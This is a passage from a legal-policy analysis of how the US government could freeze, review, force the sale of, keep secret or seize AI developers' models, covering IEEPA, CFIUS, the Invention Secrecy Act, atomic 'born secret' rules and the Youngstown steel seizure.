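The developer would answer that shareholders own shares and not the company's assets, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003). OFAC's own practice supports the developer, because OFAC automatically treats a company's property as blocked only when sanctioned persons own 50% or more of the company. A charity that collects money to spend abroad is also a poor comparison for a business with a passive foreign investor.

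The developer has the better argument, mainly because the government's reading would cover so many companies. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is a large investor in OpenAI, and most big American corporations have some foreign shareholders. If one foreign shareholder were enough to meet the foreign-interest requirement, a president who declared an emergency could freeze the property of almost any major company. The requirement would then be close to meaningless, and this kind of claim worried the majority in the tariff case.

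The government might still get what it wanted temporarily by blocking the weights while it investigated who had an interest in them. The developer would have to stop using the model until a court lifted the freeze.

### Foreign customers of American data centers

A foreign customer is a much firmer basis for using IEEPA than a small foreign shareholder. On January 19, 2021, Trump ordered Commerce to write rules making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers were renting American computers under false names, which made their attacks harder to trace. The order relied on the cyber emergency declared in 2015.

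Biden's 2023 AI order added a second duty. Cloud companies would have to report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce proposed a rule covering both duties on January 29, 2024. The rule would also have required cloud companies to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026, so cloud companies have no duty under the proposal to identify foreign customers or report those customers' training runs. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he removed the instruction to require training reports but left in place his own 2021 order on customer identity. Commerce could return to the customer identity part of the proposal.

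The proposal would have affected Americans only indirectly. A cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so it would have collected some information about Americans. But it would not have had to report an American's training run, however large.

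## Foreign-investment review and forced sales

A small foreign shareholder gives the president only a weak case for freezing an AI developer's property under IEEPA, but section 721 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4565) deals specifically with foreign investors. It lets CFIUS review a foreigner's purchase of an American business, or of certain smaller stakes in one, and lets the president undo the purchase. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, which also includes the Attorney General and the secretaries of Defense, State, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.

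### Which investments CFIUS can review

The law covers any merger, acquisition or takeover since August 1988 that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the owner uses it. A fund with 3% of an AI developer usually has no such power.

In 2018 Congress extended the law to smaller investments in three kinds of business: those that run critical infrastructure, those that develop critical technologies, and those that hold sensitive personal data about Americans. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code (2018), the investment must also give the foreigner at least one of the following:

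- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, a right to nominate a director, or a right to send an observer to board meetings
- a role in important decisions about the technology, data or infrastructure, beyond voting its shares

A powerful AI model is a "critical technology" only if it meets a definition that relies mostly on export-control lists. The definition includes emerging technologies controlled under 50 U.S.C. 4817, one of the two provisions Lutnick used against Fable 5. If his order was valid, Anthropic was arguably a critical-technology business for 18 days.

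Personal data gives CFIUS a firmer basis for jurisdiction over the big developers, because people tell chatbots about their health and finances. A new company with one secret model and no customers would have no such data, so CFIUS might be unable to review a small foreign stake in it unless the export rules covered its work.

### Deals that nobody reported

Most filings are voluntary. Companies make them because CFIUS normally can't reopen a deal it has cleared unless someone gave it false or incomplete information or seriously breached a condition.

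Filing is mandatory for certain investments in critical technology. An investor backed by a foreign government must also file when it takes a "substantial interest" in any of the three kinds of business. The statute excludes voting stakes below 10%, and Treasury's rules set the threshold at 25%. A Gulf state fund that bought 5% of an AI developer would therefore not have to file on this ground. Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025* counts 51 mandatory filings among the 140 declarations, or short-form filings, that CFIUS received in 2025.

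CFIUS can also review a deal that nobody reported, however long ago it closed. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video displays it had bought in 2020. But CFIUS pursues few unreported deals this far. According to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it considered "thousands" of them in 2025, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62, and requested filings for nine.

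A review takes up to 45 days and an investigation up to another 45, which CFIUS can extend by 15 in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to announce a decision, so the whole process can take up to 120 days. These deadlines stop running whenever government funding lapses, as it did for a total of more than 120 days in 2025. A shutdown after December 11 would stop them again.

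### What CFIUS can ask

In November 2024, Treasury published a rule in the Federal Register that widened CFIUS's power to demand information. Officials can now ask the parties to an unreported deal about its national security risks, as well as about whether CFIUS has jurisdiction. They can also question outsiders, such as banks and service providers.

One commenter objected that companies would have to answer questions about deals outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. Treasury replied that it asks only when a deal may fall under the law and may raise national security concerns. CFIUS therefore needs some foreign investment to ask about, but it doesn't have to prove jurisdiction before asking.

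If officials suspected that a foreign fund could learn about an unreleased model, they could ask the developer what the model does and what the fund has seen. The answer might be incomplete even if the chief executive is honest, because he has to certify only that a filing is accurate to the best of his knowledge, and his researchers could have hidden the model from him.

The company could still face a fine if the omission is material. Treasury refused to limit penalties to people who knew or should have known that they were leaving out relevant information. The maximum fine for a material misstatement or omission is now $5 million, up from $250,000, according to Thompson Hine's *CFIUS Issues Final Rule Enhancing Enforcement and Penalty Regulations* (2024).

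CFIUS's subpoena power comes from section 705. If that section lapses on December 11, CFIUS could still review deals and refuse to clear a filed deal until the parties answered its questions. But it might no longer be able to subpoena a bank or the parties to an unreported deal.

### Conditions and presidential orders

CFIUS can suspend a pending deal during its review. It can also negotiate or impose conditions, such as barring a foreign investor from accessing source code or requiring a company to store data in the United States. These conditions must address a risk that the deal creates. CFIUS could therefore bar a foreign fund from seeing a developer's model weights, but it would struggle to justify requiring the developer to give them to the government.

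Officials were monitoring 234 such agreements and conditions at the end of 2025. They made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024, according to the National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*.

If conditions aren't enough, the president can suspend or prohibit the deal and direct the Attorney General to seek a court order forcing a sale. Section 721 requires him to find credible evidence that the foreign investor might act in a way that threatens national security, and to judge that no other law except IEEPA gives him adequate authority to deal with the threat.

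Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the president's decision or the findings behind it. Any lawsuit challenging an action under the section must go to the D.C. Circuit. The U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* lists no amendment to the section after January 2021.

### Ralls and the right to see the evidence

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace. It notified CFIUS only after the purchase. President Obama found credible evidence that Ralls might threaten national security and ordered it to sell the projects.

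Ralls sued, arguing that it had never seen the evidence against it. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the statute's bar on judicial review did not block this due-process claim. But it dismissed the claim, reasoning that Ralls had no constitutionally protected interest in the projects and had received enough process anyway.

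In July 2014, the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.*, which LexBlog describes as the first federal appeals court ruling on a CFIUS case. According to Eversheds Sutherland's summary, the government had to give Ralls notice of its decision, the unclassified information behind it, and a chance to rebut that information. The government could keep its classified evidence secret, and the court did not decide whether Obama was right about the threat. The two sides settled in 2015.

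The Ralls ruling is most useful to an investor that already owns its stake. Most companies notify CFIUS before closing, when their rights still depend on the deal going through, so Debevoise doubted in *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) that the ruling would affect them much. A foreign fund that has held shares in an AI developer for two years is closer to Ralls's position and could demand to see the unclassified evidence before it had to sell.

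### Grindr: a sale without a presidential order

The Chinese company Beijing Kunlun Tech bought 60% of the dating app Grindr in 2016 and the rest by early 2018, without notifying CFIUS. Grindr held its users' locations and private messages, and in some cases their HIV status. A foreign intelligence service could use this information to blackmail an American official or soldier.

In 2019 CFIUS told Kunlun that its ownership of the dating app Grindr was a national security risk. CFIUS published no finding, so outsiders can't tell whether it had evidence of misuse or was only worried about the possibility. That May, Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr within about a year. In March 2020 it agreed to sell it to a group of investors for about $608 million, having paid roughly $245 million for it.

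No president had to sign an order. Kunlun had good reason to cooperate because it could look for a buyer on its own schedule and make a large profit. A legal fight would probably have won it little more than access to the unclassified evidence.

### TikTok: an order, then a statute

ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app popular in the United States, in 2017 and merged it into TikTok the following year. On August 14, 2020, President Trump cited that purchase as grounds to order ByteDance to sell the assets supporting TikTok's American business within 90 days and to give up its American users' data. He said there was credible evidence that ByteDance might act against national security. This order was separate from the IEEPA restrictions that courts blocked that autumn.

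ByteDance challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit in November 2020. CFIUS extended the deadline twice, then let it pass in December without enforcing the sale. The Biden administration paused the lawsuit and spent years negotiating security conditions with ByteDance, but they never reached a final agreement.

Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed in April 2024. It barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold its American business. The act treated TikTok as a threat because a company from a foreign adversary controlled it, so lawyers no longer had to argue about which parts of TikTok came from the Musical.ly purchase.

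The Supreme Court upheld the act two days before the deadline. Trump took office on January 20 and repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026, ByteDance transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture and kept 19.9% of it, just under the 20% at which the act treats a company as foreign-controlled. MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, took 15%.

The sale came almost five and a half years after Trump's first order. TikTok's enormous audience made a shutdown politically difficult, and a president would face less public resistance over a company that few people had heard of. But the 2024 act would not help a president with a hidden model. Apart from TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, it covers only apps and websites that have more than a million monthly users and are run by companies controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

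### Rain AI and the Saudi fund

Rain AI was a California start-up designing AI chips inspired by the brain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early investor. In 2022 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in Rain's $25 million funding round.

CFIUS later told Prosperity7 to unwind the investment, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The fund sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm. CFIUS would not comment and published no finding. Bloomberg linked the case to wider concern in Washington that Gulf funds had close ties to China.

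The president issued no section 721 orders between 2021 and 2023, so the pressure on Prosperity7 to sell its stake in Rain must have come from CFIUS alone. If the report is accurate, CFIUS was willing to force a foreign state fund out of a small AI company with early-stage technology. The sale did not give the government any of Rain's chip designs.

### Foreign money in the leading AI developers

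Gulf funds have now invested in AI companies much more important than Rain. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) described Abu Dhabi as a part-owner of Anthropic and questioned how this fits with the company's warnings about authoritarian governments. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI.

CFIUS has not publicly announced a review of any of these stakes. A review may still have taken place, because the law keeps filings confidential and the parties can stay silent. CFIUS may also have no jurisdiction over some of the investments if the funds received shares without board rights or access to technical information.

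The government has been making investment easier for some foreigners. Treasury has started a pilot program for "known investors", part of Trump's policy of speeding up reviews for trusted sources of money. Gulf funds could benefit if officials decide the funds have kept enough distance from China.

The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026) reported in June that some companies going public were excluding Chinese investors. CFIUS usually has no jurisdiction over someone who buys a few listed shares with no special rights, so this exclusion goes further than section 721 requires.

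### Golden shares

A golden share gives its holder special powers over a company, usually including vetoes, without a matching economic stake. The US government got one in U.S. Steel in 2025 through CFIUS. In January, President Biden had prohibited the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, but President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase in June on conditions. The golden share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving U.S. Steel's headquarters or shifting production abroad.

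If a foreign company tried to buy an AI developer, the government could seek a similar share in the developer. It could easily connect a veto over selling model weights abroad to the risks of foreign ownership, but would find it much harder to use those risks to justify a veto over which Americans could use the model.

Without a foreign buyer, officials would need the company's agreement or a different law. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the following June that AI developers might be next. OpenAI discussed giving the government 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* (2026). Trump presented government stakes in AI companies as a way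 for the public to share in AI profits. Ordinary shares would not automatically entitle the government to learn about a secret model, but a government-appointed director could ask about one.

### A board observer makes the difference

If Americans own every share of an AI developer that has secretly trained a model unusually good at finding software flaws, CFIUS has no transaction to review, however dangerous the model is. It therefore cannot use section 721 to question the company, impose conditions or recommend a forced sale.

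Suppose a Gulf fund buys 2% of the same developer and gets the right to send an observer to board meetings. The fund has no board vote and no control over the company. But if the developer holds sensitive data about Americans or works on a critical technology, the observer seat allows CFIUS to review the investment. The committee could ask what the observer has learned about unreleased models, require the company to exclude the observer from technical discussions, or recommend that the president order the fund to sell its stake.

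The developer could avoid most of this by selling the fund the same 2% without the seat, any technical information, or a role in important decisions. If the developer had already granted the seat and the president forced the fund to sell its stake, the developer would keep its model, and CFIUS would no longer have a foreign investor to ask about.

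## Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid Americans to disclose something they invented with their own money, even in peacetime and when no foreign investor is involved. But the government can do this only after someone has applied for a patent.

### From application to order

To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. Publishing that description could help a foreign military as well as a competitor. In 1917, Congress first let the government keep patent applications secret, but only during wartime. The 1951 act made the power permanent.

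The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office screens new applications for subjects that might affect national security. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, if the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publishing a private invention might harm national security, he must let the Defense Department and other defense agencies inspect the application. If the head of one of these agencies concludes that it would, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the Patent Office could do little more than tell the agency that the invention was already public.

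USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The least restrictive controls disclosures that would amount to an unlawful export but otherwise lets the inventor use the technical data widely. The second requires the inventor to handle classified data in the application like any other classified material. The third, a general order, covers cases that fit neither of the first two.

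An order normally lasts a year, and the agency that requested it can have it renewed any number of times. But an order in effect during a war continues until a year after hostilities end, and one in effect during a declared national emergency continues until six months after the emergency ends. Under the emergency rule, President Truman's declaration of December 1950 kept secrecy orders in effect without review until March 1979. Several national emergencies are in force today, but the Patent Office still describes the orders as lasting one year at a time, probably because the National Emergencies Act now requires a president to name the emergency powers he is using.

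An inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift or loosen an order. The office forwards the petition to the appropriate defense agency, so the agency that sought the order usually decides whether to keep it. If the agency refuses, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Patent Office expects to receive only about five petitions a year to rescind an order.

If an inventor discloses an invention that is under a secrecy order, the commissioner can treat the invention as abandoned, and the inventor then loses the patent and any claim against the government for compensation. Willful disclosure is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both. According to Nestor's law review note on private inventors, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), the ban extends to anyone who knows of the invention.

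### A license to file abroad

The act also restricts foreign applications, since inventors could otherwise avoid these rules by filing abroad first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to seek a patent on it abroad, unless six months have passed since they filed in the United States and no secrecy order is in force. An American application counts as a request for the license. Inventors without one must petition for the license separately, and the USPTO expects almost 7,000 such petitions a year.

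An inventor who files abroad without the license can lose the American patent, and doing so willfully is a crime. An inventor who did it by mistake can ask for a license afterwards. The rule covers only patent applications, so an engineer who emails an unpatented training method to a colleague in Toronto has to consider export controls instead.

### How many orders there are

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit research group, publishes the Patent Office's yearly counts of secrecy orders. Orders on private inventions are called "John Doe" orders.

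| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The figures through 2024 come from FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures have weaker sources. The number of orders in force and the number on private inventors come from *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026). The numbers of new and rescinded orders come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an anonymous web page evidently updated after that date. These numbers fit the 2024 total, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

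The Patent Office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, its director testified (USPTO (2026)). That is roughly one new secrecy order for every 4,700 applications, and one order on a private inventor for every 26,000. A former commissioner told a court that only a few dozen of the roughly 10,000 employees in the commissioner's office administer the act (IPWatchdog, *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025)).

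The Navy requested 168 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024, and the Air Force requested 113. That year's jump in orders did not come from private inventors. Of the 356 orders, 145 were the export-control type, which is the mildest.

There is no public record of a secrecy order on an AI invention. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the orders are secret. The list of subjects that the Patent Office uses to decide which applications to refer is also secret. The last readable version, from 1971, included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. FAS obtained a 2009 version with nearly everything blacked out.

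### Two encryption inventions in 1978

Private inventors challenged the system most visibly in 1978. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a device for encrypting data. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had applied for one on the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for telephones and radios. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had secrecy orders placed on both inventions that spring.

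Davida and his university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order within a couple of months. Nicolai's group also went to the press. The government lifted their order later that year, as the encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* recounts.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told Congress that the law was sound but that officials had not paid enough attention to how they applied it. He had since required a board of the agency's most senior employees to approve any new order. The House Committee on Government Operations called the order on Davida "unjustified" and refused to excuse it as a blunder by middle managers, because the statute makes the head of the agency responsible. It also criticized the Patent Office for giving the NSA too much benefit of the doubt.

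Davida and Nicolai won through publicity rather than the act's appeal procedure. An inventor without a university's support, or one more afraid of prison, might well have kept quiet.

### Suing for compensation

Once the Patent Office says it would grant the patent if not for the secrecy order, the inventor can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the order. The claim can cover damage from the order and the government's use of the invention. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more.

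This right has not been worth much to most inventors. The House committee heard that inventors had filed only 29 administrative claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. The department had denied ten and settled three before they reached court. The department argued that an order causes no damage when the government is the only possible customer and doesn't buy. Large companies did better. In 1961, for example, International Telephone and Telegraph got $1 million for past use of a radar invention, plus yearly license fees, though much of that was for use of the invention rather than the secrecy.

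Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, had a more typical result. They sued the Air Force in 2014 over a secrecy order on their patent application, seeking compensation and arguing that the order had violated their freedom of speech. The court would not hear the free-speech claim because the government had already lifted the order, which made the injury a past one. FAS's *Invention Secrecy* records that the couple settled in December 2015 for $63,000.

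Nestor points out that inventors can have trouble challenging a secrecy order in court. While the order is in force, the government can claim that a lawsuit would expose state secrets. After the government lifts it, a court may say there is nothing left to decide. She found only two relevant cases that raised the First Amendment, and in one of them the inventor failed to identify a secrecy order.

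### The inventor who never files

Suppose an AI company discovers a training method that makes models far better at finding software flaws. If the company applies for a patent, the Patent Office may show the application to the NSA, and the company may get a secrecy order. The government would then know about the method, but the application would not include the weights of any model trained with it. The order would forbid disclosing the method but not using it privately, so the company could go on training models in its own data centers.

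If the developer keeps the method as a trade secret, the Patent Office has nothing to screen and the act never applies. Most developers would have good reasons to do this anyway, because patenting a method reveals how it works to competitors, and the patent's owner would struggle to prove that a rival was using the method inside a private data center.

The House committee recognized this gap in 1980, calling the decision not to file an application "the ultimate in invention secrecy". The government had used this tactic itself in 1937, when an Army board decided that two inventions by the codebreaker William Friedman were so important that nobody should apply for patents on them.

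The Patent Office has taken the position that a secrecy order covers an invention even after the inventor abandons the application. A developer worried about secrecy orders is therefore better off never applying, so the act is least useful against those with the most to hide. An order could even help them keep an invention hidden, because a colleague who knew of the order and described the invention to a reporter would risk prison.

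### Why officials can't just classify a private model

The ordinary classification system, which marks information confidential, secret or top secret, covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. Under President Carter's 1978 order on classification, if a company's research did not draw on classified information it had received, officials could not classify the research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it.

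A president could therefore classify a model that a contractor built for the NSA, or information that the NSA supplied for training it. Classifying a government memo about a private company's model would bind the officials who read the memo, but it would not classify the company's own files.

The June 2026 executive order on AI has officials build a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA makes the final decision on each model. The government can classify the benchmark because it is the government's own work, but the models still belong to the companies. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, worried that the people who built a model might not learn how it scored if they lacked security clearances.

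Officials have sometimes claimed more power over private research than they had. In April 1977, two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which was funding academic research on codes, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over the field. The foundation's staff had found two years earlier that no such directive covered research. One of the visitors said they would have to get a law passed. The House committee later found no law or policy supporting the NSA's claim, and no evidence that private ideas about codes were "born classified".

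### Atomic secrets and *The Progressive*

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on who created the information, so read literally, it covers a weapon design that a physicist works out at home from library books. This is why people call such information "born secret".

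The government tested this reading in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data, and in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish it.

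Warren's order was a prior restraint, meaning it prohibited speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified study of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the bomb article was different because the Vietnam study covered past events and because Congress had expressly authorized injunctions to protect Restricted Data. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

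The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November. The born-secret rule is still in the statute, but the main court decision supporting it is a preliminary ruling by one district judge.

The case also shows a practical weakness of the rule. Morland and the letter's author had each pieced together similar information without a leaked document, and an injunction against one did not stop the other.

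### A born-secret rule for AI

Mark and Scher (2025), who work for two nonprofits concerned with AI risk, examine in *Governing AI R&D* whether Congress could treat some AI research in the same way. They compare chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. If a published algorithm let a terrorist group or a hostile state train a dangerous model, controlling finished models would not be enough. Agencies would also need the power to classify the research, including research done outside government.

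They accept that this would be a classic prior restraint. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect academic research to get full First Amendment protection and commercial research to get some protection, though perhaps less than academic research.

A general paper on training would almost never meet that test. Someone would have to read it, obtain thousands of chips, train a model and then misuse it, and other people could intervene at each stage. The government could point out that Warren blocked *The Progressive*'s article even though it was also several steps from an explosion. But that case concerned a single weapon with no civilian use, while hospitals and hackers alike could use a more efficient way to train a model.

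The Justice Department has itself questioned restrictions of this kind, advising in May 1978 that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on scientists' ideas about cryptography. A federal court in California took a similar view in 1996, treating the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's encryption software as speech. Mark and Scher caution that the *Bernstein* litigation left no binding precedent.

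Model weights are easier to restrict than research papers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because they don't convey ideas to human readers. A law that barred the release of weights for a model with a proven ability to help make biological weapons would have a much better chance in court than a law classifying everything about how to train one.

In 1946 the government had just built the atomic bomb and controlled most of what anyone in the country knew about it, so Congress was mostly protecting the government's own secrets. Modern AI, by contrast, was developed by private companies and universities around the world, which have already published much of the underlying science. An American born-secret rule would not bind laboratories in other countries, including China.

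Even a valid rule of this kind would do little about a hidden capability, because insiders who hide a model already say nothing about it. Like a secrecy order, the rule could also make it a crime for a colleague to expose them.

Another part of the Atomic Energy Act, Section 151, would be more useful. It requires anyone who makes an invention useful for producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to describe it fully to the government, without being asked, within 180 days of realizing this, unless they file a patent application on it in that time. The section is included in *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, the World Intellectual Property Organization's collection of patent laws.

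An AI version of the Invention Secrecy Act could require developers to report privately when they find that a model has certain dangerous abilities. The First Amendment objection would be much weaker, because a confidential report to the government does not stop anyone from speaking. Congress would have to write the law. Insiders could still stay quiet, but doing so would be an offense, which it is not under the current Act.

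## The 1952 steel seizure and the seizure powers that remain

Secrecy orders, freezes and forced sales don't give the government possession of a technology, but seizure does. On April 8, 1952, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. A president who wants to seize an AI system, or the data center that runs it, has to consider that decision and the few seizure statutes still in force.

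### A strike and a takeover

The steelworkers' contracts ran out on December 31, 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea. Truman had referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, but neither the board nor federal mediators could get a deal. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. Nearly all weapons needed steel, and Truman believed a stoppage would endanger soldiers in the field, so he signed the seizure order a few hours before the deadline.

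Little changed inside the mills. The Secretary told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the United States, and the companies could still pay dividends and interest. But the order also let the Secretary set wages and working conditions, which the companies and the union had been fighting over.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, but an appeals court suspended his injunction the same day, so the government still held the mills when the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, on June 2. The strike then went ahead and lasted 53 days.

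### Why Truman lost

The government's lawyers defended the seizure under the president's constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief, and did not claim that any statute authorized it. Justice Hugo Black rejected both arguments in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Congress could authorize the taking of private property, he wrote, but keeping labor disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

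Truman had passed over three statutes. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him seek an injunction delaying the strike for up to 80 days. The DPA, as it then stood, let him condemn the mills through the courts, a process the government called too cumbersome and slow. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 let him seize a plant that refused or failed to fill a defense order, but he had not followed its procedure.

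While writing the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress had also refused to grant this exact power, rejecting an amendment that would have let the government seize plants in an emergency. Without that vote, Truman could have argued more plausibly that Congress had never considered the problem and that he was filling a gap.

Justice Jackson classified the seizure by elimination. The government had conceded that Congress had not authorized it, so it could not belong in the category where presidential power is strongest. It did not belong in the zone of twilight either, because Congress had covered the seizure of private property in three statutes that were inconsistent with Truman's action. That left the weakest category, where the president could win only if the Constitution put such seizures beyond the control of Congress, and Jackson thought it did not.

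The ruling leaves a president more power to seize property than Black's opinion suggests. According to the encyclopedia article *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and Justice William O. Douglas insisted on specific authority for every seizure of private property. Justice Tom Clark thought a president had extensive power of his own in a grave emergency, unless Congress had set a procedure for handling it. Justice Harold Burton did not decide what power a president would have if an invasion or attack were imminent.

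A president who seized a model could therefore argue that Congress has never dealt with AI, and that the danger is closer to an attack than to a strike. The developer would answer that Congress has set conditions for seizing defense supplies in general, and that the president ignored them. If officials only wanted a better model for the military, the developer should win. The president would have a much better chance if he could show that someone was about to use the model to shut down the power grid.

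Another refusal by Congress to grant seizure power could strengthen the developer's case. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. If Congress voted down a clause granting such a power, AI companies could cite that vote as the steel companies cited the 1947 vote, but a draft without a vote is weak evidence for either side.

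### What is left in the statute books

Title II of the DPA let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials urgently needed for national defense, and condemn land. It would have been the best fit for seizing a rack of servers or a drive holding model weights, but it lapsed in 1953. What remains of the DPA lets the government direct a company's production but not take over the company, though Baker noted that some people still think of it as a law for nationalizing industry.

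Four other provisions matter most for an AI developer.

| Statute | When the president can use it | A data center? | Model weights? | Staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | After a company refuses or fails to fill a defense order, even in peacetime | Probably, if the company that refused the order controls it | Doubtful | No |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | After a company refuses a defense order, in war or when war is imminent | Possibly | Doubtful | No |
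| 47 U.S.C. 606 | After a proclamation of war or a threat of war (for radio, any national emergency) | Its communications links | No | No |
| 28 U.S.C. 1498 | At any time | No | Use of a patent or copyright in them, but not possession | No |

### Taking over a plant that refuses an order

Section 18, which Truman ignored, is still law as 50 U.S.C. 3816, *Utilization of industry*. It requires no war or declared emergency, and it will not expire with the DPA on December 11. In January 1991, after the DPA had lapsed shortly before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place orders under section 18.

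The president must first determine that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. An agency can then place an order with anyone who operates a "plant, mine, or other facility" that can produce them. If the company doesn't deliver the right goods on time, the president can immediately take possession of the facility and operate it to produce the goods. An executive who willfully refuses to give the order priority or fill it can go to prison for up to three years.

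Orders that require payments above $25 million take longer, because the president must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days of continuous session, during which either house can block the order. The one-house veto is probably unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), but the waiting period may survive without it. Officials could avoid the wait by offering $20 million for one copy of a model. The developer would reply that fair compensation was far above $25 million, so the order was invalid from the start.

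A data center could be an "other facility", though it is less clear that a model is an article or a material. Title I of the DPA covers services, but section 3816 doesn't mention them, so the section is a poor basis for demanding access to a model that the developer runs on its own computers. The weights are a file, and in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute means physical things and does not include data sent electronically. The government could order a hard drive with the weights on it. The drive is plainly an article, but a judge might well treat the order as one for the weights, since nobody would pay millions for the drive alone.

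The statute also limits the president to seizing a facility "of such person", meaning the company that failed to fill the order. Anthropic runs its models partly on computers that belong to Amazon and Google. If Anthropic refused an order, the government would have to argue that a rented cluster is Anthropic's facility. The government could send the order to the cloud company instead, but that company doesn't own the weights and may not have the keys to decrypt them.

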